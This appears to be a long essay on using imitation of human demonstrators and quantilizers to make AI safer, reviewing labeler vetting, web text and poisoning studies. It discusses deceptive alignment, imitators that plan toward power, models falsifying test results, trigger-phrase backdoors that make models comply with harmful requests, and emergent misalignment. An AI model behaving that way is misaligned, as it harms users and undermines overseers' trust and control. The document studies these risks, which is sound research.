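An imitator that averaged the two explanations would choose option C 5% of the time. This imitator never chooses it, because under one credible explanation the person wouldn't.

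If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the person to choose an action by itself. A quantilizer built on it then satisfies Q(*a*) ≤ P(*a*)/*q* for every action it chooses without help, and the εC term disappears. The developer must not scale the imitator's action probabilities up from a total of 90% to 100%, since that would bring the gap back. If the probabilities of the available actions add up to less than *q*, the quantilizer has to ask for help with the rest.

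A parameter α controls how readily the imitator drops an explanation. If the true explanation starts with weight *w*, the probability that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/*w*. A smaller α is safer, but the imitator then keeps more explanations and asks for help more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that these requests become rarer over time, though they need not stop.

A simulated travel agency illustrates the design. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom has particular tastes and leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching them. The imitator started with about half a million possible explanations of the employee's choices. Over 32,768 time steps, around 12,300 of which would have involved a request from a client, it asked the employee for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

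The example is favorable because the true explanation was one of the half million. Any list of models is unlikely to include an exact match for a real person, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider the assumption that it does one of the main weaknesses of their results. Their guarantee for long sequences is also loose, because it keeps an event unlikely only if the event was extremely unlikely when the demonstrator was acting.

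The exact method also takes far too much computation to run on a large model, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no leading language model that used anything like it. A developer could instead train several models and take the lowest probability for each response. Where a catastrophe is possible, they were reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant explanations. Models that start from the same pretrained network may all overestimate the probability of a response, and then even the lowest estimate is too high.

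### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey tested quantilizers on cloned human behavior in three simple video games, each with a proxy score that differed from the performance he wanted. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true measure subtracted a penalty for doing so.

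For each quantilizer, he ranked the recorded games by the proxy, kept the top fraction *q*, and trained a neural network to imitate the players in those games. He compared these networks with one trained to imitate the players in all the games and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

| Game | Who played | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
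|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | The experimenter, 901 games | Stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Carey and a student volunteer, more than 3,700 games | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at *q* = 0.01, about the same at larger *q* |
| Video Pinball | Players in an existing dataset, 380 games | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

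The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizer in all three games, but they clearly outperformed plain imitation only in Hopper. The people who leaned forward most in Hopper also tended to perform well, so the selected games were better examples.

Carey's theorems had suggested a different result. A quantilizer has the best guarantee when a game has no unscored benefits, and of the three games, only Video Pinball had none. He named as possible sources of error that the network learns from a limited sample of human play and that it reproduces even that sample imperfectly. A small *q* limits the sample further, since keeping the top 1% of 380 pinball games would leave about four.

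The way a network turns its predictions into actions can also make its behavior less human. In Hopper, the trained networks averaged the predicted movements at each joint. If a player pushes a joint forward half the time and backward half the time, the average is no push, which the player may never have chosen.

These experiments used small networks and only five training runs for each setting, and Carey didn't measure the imitation gap separately. They also differ from drawing many responses from a finished language model and selecting among them. Still, they are a direct test of quantilization on human demonstrations, and in two of the three games, imitating the players without selection did better than quantilizing.

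### When failure is easier to copy than success

An imperfect imitation can be much worse than a clumsier version of the people it copies. Christiano gives an example in *Against mimicry*. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks, succeeding 95% of the time in about three seconds and knocking the pile over the other 5% of the time. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

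By several natural standards, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The person fails in 5% of the demonstrations but never succeeds slowly, so a slow success would immediately distinguish the robot from the person. KL(robot‖person) is about 3 nats if the robot always fails, but infinite if it has any chance of succeeding slowly. Yet the person wants the robot to succeed slowly and carefully.

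Something similar could happen with a language model. Suppose expert programmers include a difficult security check 95% of the time and forget it 5% of the time. A model that cannot write the check can still write programs without it in a professional style. If it always does so, its programs have the security flaw 20 times as often as the experts' programs do. A quantilizer can't fix this by selecting from the base distribution, because no program in it contains the check.

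Christiano thought it sensible to fall back on maximization, for example by training the robot to earn a high rating for how well it reproduces the intended behavior. This would reward the slow success. But the rating is another proxy score, so the designers would again have to worry about an agent that exploits the score's errors, which is the problem they chose a human base to avoid.

### Might an imitator learn to plan?

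Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, describes a more dangerous kind of error. People plan, so a flexible model that imitates their decisions will probably learn some form of planning, but it is unlikely to learn exactly the human form. It could then plan toward goals its demonstrators don't share, and seek power or resources to achieve them.

A person may plan only a few months ahead, or be satisfied once a goal is mostly achieved. A model trained to imitate that person might learn to plan without either limit. In ordinary tasks the model and the person would often make the same decisions, so the demonstrations might not reveal the difference. Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He noted that small mistakes in imitation might be harmless, and that developers might restrict the kinds of models they train to exclude this sort of planning.

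Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to this and five other arguments that imitation could lead to human extinction. They first observe that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. They argue that an AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. Since training pushes a model toward being indistinguishable from people, anyone who predicts this outcome must explain very carefully how the training fails.

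Cohen and Hutter disagree with Krueger. They argue that the data would be strong evidence against an unlimited planner. A model has to fit all of its demonstrations, and people are lazy, leave tasks unfinished and never seize the world's resources to make sure that a report is accurate. A model that planned like a person in most situations and without limits in a few others would be needlessly complicated. If a slightly different model fits the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably find it.

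This reply is persuasive if the learner compares complete explanations. But neural networks learn gradually, and a network might acquire a general ability to plan before it learns the limits people place on their plans. If developers stopped training too early, they could end up with a model that plans without those limits. Neither side of the exchange offers an experiment to show whether this happens in practice.

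Cohen and Hutter also address deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model contains a planner with its own goals that imitates people during training so that it can act differently later. They answer that the planner's only useful task during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people. A component that always approved would do this equally well, so training should gradually replace the planner with one. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive and depends partly on how developers build the network.

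### Does the defense survive selection?

Cohen and Hutter defend using an imitator as it is. They explicitly exclude reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious danger. Both also worked on the KL theorem, which is compatible with this position. In the Mixtral study, Cohen and colleagues observed that simple unhumanlike behavior is fairly unlikely when sampling directly from an imitator, but that an agent can benefit from seeking it out. A quantilizer lies between direct sampling and such an agent, and a smaller *q* moves it closer to the agent.

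The argument from indistinguishability weakens accordingly, because selection can make an imitation that nobody could detect beforehand obvious. Suppose a judge sees one output, equally likely to come from a person or the model, and has to say which produced it. If the total variation distance between human and model outputs is 0.001, even a perfect judge is right at most 50.05% of the time. If a quantilizer then selects from the model's outputs with *q* = 0.01, and human outputs are selected in the same way, the distance between the two selected sets can grow to 0.1, and the judge can be right 55% of the time. At *q* = 0.001, the distance can reach 1, and the judge can be right every time.

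Part of the defense is stronger. Cohen and Hutter address the worry that a model might play a villainous AI in a story. They point out that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so their stories may describe a successful takeover but don't contain a plan that would work. If the model gives working plans negligible probability, choosing from its best 1% won't produce one. This protection depends on the model having roughly human abilities. It is weaker for a model that combines the knowledge of thousands of specialists, or for a quantilizer that selects the best of a billion attempts.

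The important comparison is between *q* and the probability of a catastrophic plan under the model. One model might give such plans a total probability of one in a trillion, and another might give them one in a thousand in some unfamiliar situation. Both might pass for human in an ordinary test, and the argument from indistinguishability doesn't give a probability that would distinguish them.

The defense is also only about extinction, and most of the harms a quantilizer might do are smaller. People sometimes falsify a test result or hide a mistake, so a model that did this slightly more often than its demonstrators would still seem human. If the proxy score counts passed tests, falsified results will be among the outputs a quantilizer is most likely to select.

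## Do demonstrations by vetted labelers supply the trust the argument needs?

A developer who wants a trustworthy human base distribution could choose people carefully and pay them to write the demonstrations. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a family of language models it built from GPT-3 before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the hiring, instructions and data in detail, which makes the project a good test of what vetting can establish.

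### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It selected them with four criteria:

- Flagging: candidates marked text that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the marks with their own.
- Ranking: candidates ordered several model responses by quality, and the researchers again checked for agreement.
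- Writing: candidates answered sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
- Range: candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average rating of 6 for writing, but the final choice was subjective.

Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts with demonstrations in the training set, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. While the labelers were producing training data, the instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations of the models.

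The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when comparing model responses. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test. This group agreed 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labelers did. So there is no sign that screening made people's judgments more consistent or changed them much. Agreement had been a problem in earlier work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with Scale AI's labelers only 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries, though figures from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

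### What the screening measured

The harmlessness condition requires that the demonstrators rarely do the harm in question. OpenAI's test measured whether candidates recognized offensive text, agreed with the researchers about quality and wrote tactfully. A dishonest person who writes well could pass it. The test didn't give candidates anything to misuse, such as passwords, money or medical records, so it provides very little evidence of how they would behave with power or access.

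The screening is relevant evidence for a narrower harm, such as offensive language. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models sentence openings, some of them toxic, and had people rate the continuations. The model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic of those compared. Its continuations also fitted the openings worst, and the researchers suspected it might be writing very short or degenerate responses.

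The instruction to put helpfulness first is a bigger problem. In Carey's version of the argument, a teacher can leave a rule unsaid only if the teacher follows it in the demonstrations. A labeler who followed OpenAI's instructions might help with a request that the same person would refuse from a stranger. Ouyang and colleagues thought that their models' greatest limitation was perhaps that the models usually obeyed the user even when this could cause real-world harm. The labelers' good character could not prevent this, because their job was to follow the instructions.

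### Expert contractors

The market for such work has since grown and shifted toward professionals. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that the start-up Mercor recruits tens of thousands of professionals for part-time work that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026.

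Labelers' pay varies widely by platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised rates for roles open to US residents. On December 4, 2026, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the screening from a worker's side. Katya, a writer who had lost her job to ChatGPT, had a video interview with an AI that had read her résumé. Mercor then offered her work on condition that she sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who invented questions users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took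 hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what it was for.

A background check is closer to what the harmlessness condition needs than anything in OpenAI's test, because it can turn up past misconduct. It will miss misconduct that nobody reported. The monitoring software helps the company catch cheating, but it only shows how people behave while the company is watching them.

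Labelers' incentives are mixed. In a feature for The Verge that Longreads excerpted, Josh Dzieza wrote that decent earnings depend partly on satisfying "each platform's unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Such a metric is a proxy for the quality of a worker's output, and it can fail in the same way as the proxies that AI agents optimize. A contractor who needs to keep their scores high has a reason to rush, to write whatever reviewers tend to approve, or to paste in a model's answer.

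Job insecurity adds to the pressure. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and then canceled it. The company offered her another on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep. Her case doesn't show how common this is, but few people do their most careful work when they are tired and unsure the job will last.

High pay probably attracts people with rarer skills and gives them more to lose if they are caught cheating. It also gives them more reason to please whoever checks their work. We can't tell from the advertised rates which effect is stronger. Skill is also weak evidence of trustworthiness, since how well a lawyer drafts contracts tells us little about how they treat a client's money.

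### Short answers, one for each prompt

The relevance of demonstrations depends on how closely the labelers' situations resemble the AI's, and InstructGPT's demonstrations were very short. Answers to prompts that labelers had written averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 tokens or fewer, about one sentence. Answers to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens. OpenAI had screened its labelers for how they handled sensitive subjects, but annotators marked only 0.9% of the training prompts as having sensitive content, or about 115 prompts if that share holds for the whole set.

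Suppose a company wants an agent to reconcile its accounts. The job takes hundreds of steps, and at step 200 the agent may find that the totals don't match and that changing one entry would hide the problem. A labeler who has written a thousand good one-sentence answers has never shown the developer what they would do in that situation.

Expert contractors spend hours on a task, so their answers can cover longer pieces of work. But they write for an imaginary user. If a lawyer's demonstration contains bad advice, no client loses a case, and the lawyer never has to decide whether to admit the mistake.

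A quantilizer needs a range of good responses to the same prompt. OpenAI's data contain as many demonstrations as prompts, so each prompt had only one. A model trained on them may produce many different responses to a prompt, but that range has to come from how people answered other prompts. The developer can't tell which responses another labeler might have written and which are the model's mistakes. Collecting demonstrations of each prompt from several people would help the developer tell them apart.

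Vetting can also reduce variety. OpenAI favored candidates who agreed with its researchers, and kept the team small so that it could communicate closely with the labelers. Detailed instructions and lists of criteria for an ideal answer tend to have the same effect. These practices improve the average answer but leave a quantilizer fewer human alternatives to choose from.

OpenAI also didn't choose the checkpoint that imitated its labelers best. It trained the models for 16 passes through the demonstrations. After the first pass, they became worse at predicting demonstrations they hadn't trained on, a sign that they were fitting details of the training examples. OpenAI continued because people gave the later models higher ratings. That was sensible for a product, but a quantilizer's guarantee depends on how closely the model matches the labelers, and higher ratings don't measure that.

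### The problem of voice

When a user asks to cancel a subscription, the labeler writes what a good AI assistant ought to say, but doesn't cancel anything. The demonstration therefore records the labeler's idea of a character, and people can write characters who are much better than themselves, as when a dishonest novelist writes an honest judge.

The assistant character began informally. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got helpful behavior from Anthropic's language models by placing 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's request. Two of the researchers had written the conversations ad hoc. The assistant in them never refused a dangerous request or resisted manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior. Askell and colleagues credited the personality that the conversations suggested.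 The models must have learned the missing parts of that personality in pretraining.

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, made this gap the center of a long essay on the assistant. Developers started with a character that they had barely specified, and models had to fill it in. In a comment on *the void*, nostalgebraist wrote that most or all of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants have one of two origins. Either people chose them early on, perhaps without much thought, or they came from models' attempts to supply details that nobody had specified. If so, a developer who vets labelers learns little about the parts of the character that the labelers never wrote.

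*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, by Solaiman and Dennison, describes an especially clear case of a writer expressing positions chosen by others. The two OpenAI researchers wrote statements of the positions GPT-3 should take on sensitive topics, then hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions in line with them. They gave the writer outlines for ten of the answers, and checked and edited the other 70. For example, the writer answered a question about what makes a person beautiful by explaining that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations. The writer was producing what the researchers wanted a model to say, so the answer gives no information about how the writer treats people.

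In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, each such example is evidence about what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and the model becomes more likely to behave like that character elsewhere.

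Their evidence includes experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the same answers no longer had this effect. A decent assistant might write flawed code on request, but adding the flaws unasked suggests malice. The difference between the two results is hard to explain if a model simply copies responses. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether a model might have goals of its own beyond those of the character.

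If the account is roughly right, a labeler's character matters only through what their text implies about the Assistant, so a kind but careless labeler could do more damage than a selfish one who follows the instructions well.

The character may also change during use. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how closely a model's internal activity resembles its activity when playing the Assistant. Anthropic's summary places evaluators, consultants and analysts close to the Assistant, and ghosts and hermits far from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, drifted steadily away from the Assistant. A developer could not foresee this from a set of one-sentence demonstrations, because each ends before any drift could begin.

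The problem of voice is smaller when the text is itself the work. A programmer who writes a sorting function for a demonstration uses the same habits and shortcuts as usual, so demonstrations of code, translation or proofreading are fairly direct evidence of how people do those jobs. They are weaker evidence of what the same people would do if they could gain by cheating.

### Is a written ideal safer than ordinary conduct?

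People often behave worse than they think they should, because they are tired, frightened or tempted. A labeler can think about the right answer in advance, follow advice and have a colleague check the result. A base distribution built from demonstrations of how labelers think they should act might therefore do less harm than one built from a faithful record of how the same people act at work.

Solaiman and Dennison's experiment partly supports this reply. After GPT-3 trained on the 80 answers, human evaluators who didn't know which model they were judging rated its responses as closer to the intended positions, and the responses scored as less toxic on an automated measure. Training on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia had a weaker effect on toxicity. The evaluators' ratings improved more for larger models. So a small number of written ideals can change what a model writes, at least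 on the topics they address. The experiment did not have the model take actions or give it access to anything.

An ideal can also include rules that ordinary human conduct doesn't. In a reply to nostalgebraist, Sam Marks argued that the best behavior for a person may not be the best behavior for an AI. People may admire an employee who secretly resists a wrongful order. But Marks thought it plausible that developers who can't verify an AI's values should want it to act openly and be extremely cautious about taking power away from people. An AI trained on a record of admirable human behavior would learn the secret resistance too.

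Two other replies make the gap in the character seem less alarming. Chris Leong pointed out that developers now write detailed specifications of how their models should behave, which leaves less for a model to invent. Richard Ngo argued that people also start with vague identities, such as "I'm polite", and work out the details as they go. The comparison is fair, but an employer can look at how an adult has done this over twenty years, and a newly trained assistant has no such history.

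The main weakness of a written ideal is that the labeler risks almost nothing by writing it. Having the assistant admit an expensive mistake takes a labeler a few seconds, whereas an accountant who admits one at work may lose a job. The accountant's admission is therefore much better evidence that a person will stay honest when tempted. In the case for a human base, the evidence about doctors' values was of the accountant's kind, since it came from how rarely doctors harm their patients.

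A description of ideal behavior also includes only what its writer thinks of. A cook who never leaves a knife near children protects them without having to remember the rule, but someone sitting at a desk and describing an ideal cook may get the recipe perfectly right and forget to mention keeping knives away from children.

An ideal demonstration can also become false when a model repeats it. Askell and colleagues warned that an honest AI can't simply imitate the responses of a seemingly honest expert. A travel agent can truthfully offer to book a flight, but if a model with no booking system learns to make the same offer, the offer is false.

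### What clean demonstrations can prove

A developer who doubts the labelers could instead read every demonstration to check that none contains the harm. The rule of three, a standard result in statistics, shows how much this can establish.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all the demonstrations these people might write contains the harm. The chance that *n* independent demonstrations are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean set at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

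(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 13,000 clean demonstrations, roughly the size of InstructGPT's set, the labelers' harm rate could still be as high as 0.023%. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can make harm up to 100 times as likely, so the limit rises to 2.3% even if the model imitates the labelers perfectly.

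| Clean, independent demonstrations | Limit on the harm rate | Limit after selection at *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 2.6% | No protection |
| 13,000 | 0.023% | 2.3% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 0.0001% |

The row for 115 uses the estimated number of sensitive prompts in InstructGPT's training set. If a harm can occur only in response to such prompts, the other 12,600 demonstrations provide no evidence about it.

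These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. But they depend on assumptions that favor the developer. OpenAI built many of its demonstrations from the same instruction using different sets of examples, so they were not independent. If every instruction had produced five demonstrations that were either all clean or all harmful, the 13,000 demonstrations would count as only 2,600 independent ones, and the limit after selection would be about 12%.

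The demonstrations also came from only about 40 people. Even if a developer knew that all 40 would resist a particular temptation, up to about 7% of the people the same hiring process would select might give in to it.

The developer must also recognize the harm in the text. If readers notice only half of the harmful demonstrations, the limits double, to 0.046% before selection and 4.6% after it. Ouyang and colleagues originally asked labelers to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use them. Instructions for resetting a password look the same whether someone uses them on their own account or to break into another person's.

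No developer could read the 300 million demonstrations in the last row of the table, but records of how people behave can cover that many decisions. Suppose a group of hospitals has careful records of 300 million occasions on which its pharmacists handled addictive drugs, with only 30 thefts. That is one theft per ten million occasions, among people who had the opportunity to steal and something to gain from it. Some thefts will have escaped notice, and the records don't cover other kinds of harm. Still, they are evidence of how the pharmacists behave when they have real access, and Ouyang and colleagues do not report having such evidence for any of their labelers.

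## Can text by unvetted internet authors serve as the trusted base?

Most of the text used to train a language model comes from people whom its developers didn't screen, instruct or pay. Developers gather this text in bulk for pretraining, and they may also select some of it, such as popular forum answers, as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning.

Some developers have also fine-tuned models on chat logs that users shared online. In those logs a person wrote the questions but a model wrote the answers, so the demonstrations are synthetic data even though they came from the web.

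The selection of pretraining text is coarse. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model of that name, describes filtering 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Automatic filters removed pages with banned words in their addresses, text that was very short, very long or repetitive, and text not in English, which left about 15% of the documents. The filters did not check whether a page was true or who had written it.

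### LIMA's thousand examples

A well-known test of forum answers as demonstrations dates from 2023. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMa model, which has 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 examples:

| Source of the responses | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology forums | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other forums | 200 | 530 |
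| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for fiction | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a research dataset | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

Unvetted authors wrote three quarters of the examples and, because their responses were longer, about 90% of the response text.

The researchers vetted the text instead of the people who wrote it. From Stack Exchange, they took the top answer to each question if it scored at least 10, and dropped answers that were too short, too long or in the first person. They chose the Reddit stories by hand because the most popular posts were often jokes or trolling.

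Crowd workers rated LIMA's responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, a good result for its time. LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training data included only 13 toxic or malicious prompts, and the researchers wrote a full or partial refusal for each. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

### Does fine-tuning only set the style?

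Zhou and colleagues took their result as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, vetting the demonstrators matters less than it seems to, because they would set the tone of a response, but its substance, including anything harmful, would come from the internet authors in the pretraining data.

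Some later work supports the hypothesis. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put examples and hints about content into the prompts of pretrained models. Without fine-tuning, these models gave responses as close to those of fine-tuned models as the fine-tuned models' responses were to each other. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how long a program has to be to get good performance out of a pretrained model. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough.

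The main criticism of the superficial alignment hypothesis concerns reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of math problems. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar split in a one-billion-parameter model, which learned the form of an answer from minimal fine-tuning and improved its reasoning during later reinforcement learning.

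Demonstrators therefore affect more than a model's style, at least when they teach a skill. None of these studies measured rare harmful behavior. A few kilobytes of good text may be enough to redirect a model, which is worrying because the same amount of bad text might be enough too.

### What a bad minority becomes after selection

Suppose a share *w* of the base's responses to a prompt are harmful, and all of them have higher proxy scores than the harmless ones. The quantilizer keeps all the harmful responses, so their share rises to *w*/*q*, as it did for the one harmful plan among 1,000. If *w* = 0.1% and *q* = 1%, their share rises to 10%. Once *w* reaches *q*, the quantilizer can choose only harmful responses.

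Usually only some of the harmful responses will score above the cut. If that share is *s*, the chance becomes *ws*/*q*. For the same *w* and *q*:

| Harmful responses above the cut | Chance of a harmful response |
|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| None | 0% |

When 1% of the harmful responses are in the top 1%, the score doesn't favor or penalize harm, and selection leaves the share unchanged.

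Harmful text tends to rank high when the harm itself raises the score. A program may run faster because its author left out a security check, and an investment plan may promise higher returns because it is a fraud. A score based on popularity would favor the jokes and trolling that the LIMA researchers had to sort through on Reddit. Harmful text that is also bad at the task, such as insults or spam posted in answer to a question about taxes, tends to rank low.

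A score can also reward presentation. Raghavendra and colleagues compared a model trained on LIMA's examples with one trained on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA-style model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the math-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the LIMA-style model's responses 84.4% of the time and the math-trained model's 0.24% of the time. A quantilizer that used this judge as its proxy would favor well-presented wrong answers.

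*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) analysed 3 million web pages and classed 4.1% of those from Common Crawl as toxic, compared with 3.9% and 2.1% of those from the filtered datasets FineWeb and C4. More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl were sexual content, which would rarely rank among the best responses to a request for tax advice. But 0.82% of pages were in the illegal activities category. If the same share of a model's responses were of that kind and ranked above all the others, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% would return one 82% of the time.

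A share of web pages gives only a rough estimate of *w*, because a model's responses depend on the prompt. Harmful responses may be almost absent for one question and common for another.

### How few bad examples change a model

A model may also reproduce harmful text out of proportion to its share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch on data in which they had planted documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but about 250 made models of every size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, write gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

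The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent, and in a related experiment further training on clean text weakened the effect. Gibberish would also score badly on almost any proxy, so a quantilizer would avoid it if the base offered an alternative. But Souly and colleagues also planted examples in fine-tuning data that made a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and there too the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. After such a trigger, *w* could be close to 1, and ordinary tests would miss it.

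Strangers can plant text in public comment fields, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that some of it would reach pretraining data despite the quality filters.

Training on bad examples can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behavior that fine-tuning causes on prompts outside the subject of the training data. The definition excludes changes that are simply a loss of ability. In the original case, models that learned to write insecure code then expressed a desire to harm people.

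Several experiments have varied the share of bad examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000. They also tracked what they named the "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the network that was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added bad medical advice to an ordinary fine-tuning set and tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with harmless conversations, then asked general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

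| Bad share of the training set | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, medical advice | Qwen2.5-7B | Honesty score fell by 25% |
| 1%, medical advice | Llama 3.1 8B | Honesty score fell by 8% |
| 5%, code or health advice | GPT-4o | Toxic persona feature rose, but tests found no misaligned answers |
| 20%, code | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% of answers misaligned normally, 22% in the Python format |
| 25%, health advice | GPT-4o | Mild misalignment |
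| 75%, code | GPT-4o | Mild misalignment |

These results don't show a safe threshold, and some are noisy. On a second test, the Llama model trained with 5% bad advice was less deceptive than the one trained with none. Fine-tuning can also cause some misalignment without bad examples. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences.

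The effect of bad examples in a training set depends on which ones it contains as well as how many. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on 5% of a collection of bad advice. Depending on which 5% they chose, the models gave misaligned answers about 20% or up to 60% of the time. Removing the advice that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. The classifier was much more useful when half of the collection was good advice, because it could tell the good from the bad.

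In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Harmful text from one part of the internet could have a similar effect. *w* would look tiny averaged over all prompts, but it could exceed *q* on prompts that resemble that text.

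### Are bad examples by people less contagious?

Nearly all the evidence for emergent misalignment comes from bad examples that a language model wrote. Training on human mistakes seems to cause less of it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code from public repositories and on people's wrong answers to math questions. Among the models that stayed coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active.

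Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment. Many of these were about villains, domination and manipulation. Among models fine-tuned on lightly cleaned versions of the documents, the most misaligned gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time, and about a third of its answers were incoherent. After fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote with the same documents as inspiration, the misaligned share reached almost 11%, with much less incoherence.

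Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing made the difference. This matters for forum answers, which already have the format. The wrong math answers also had that format and did little damage, which suggests that phrasing is important. But a mistake in algebra is also much less malicious than a villain's speech.

Human mistakes can do harm even if they don't spread to other subjects, since a model that imitates insecure code will write insecure code.

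### Characters unlike any person

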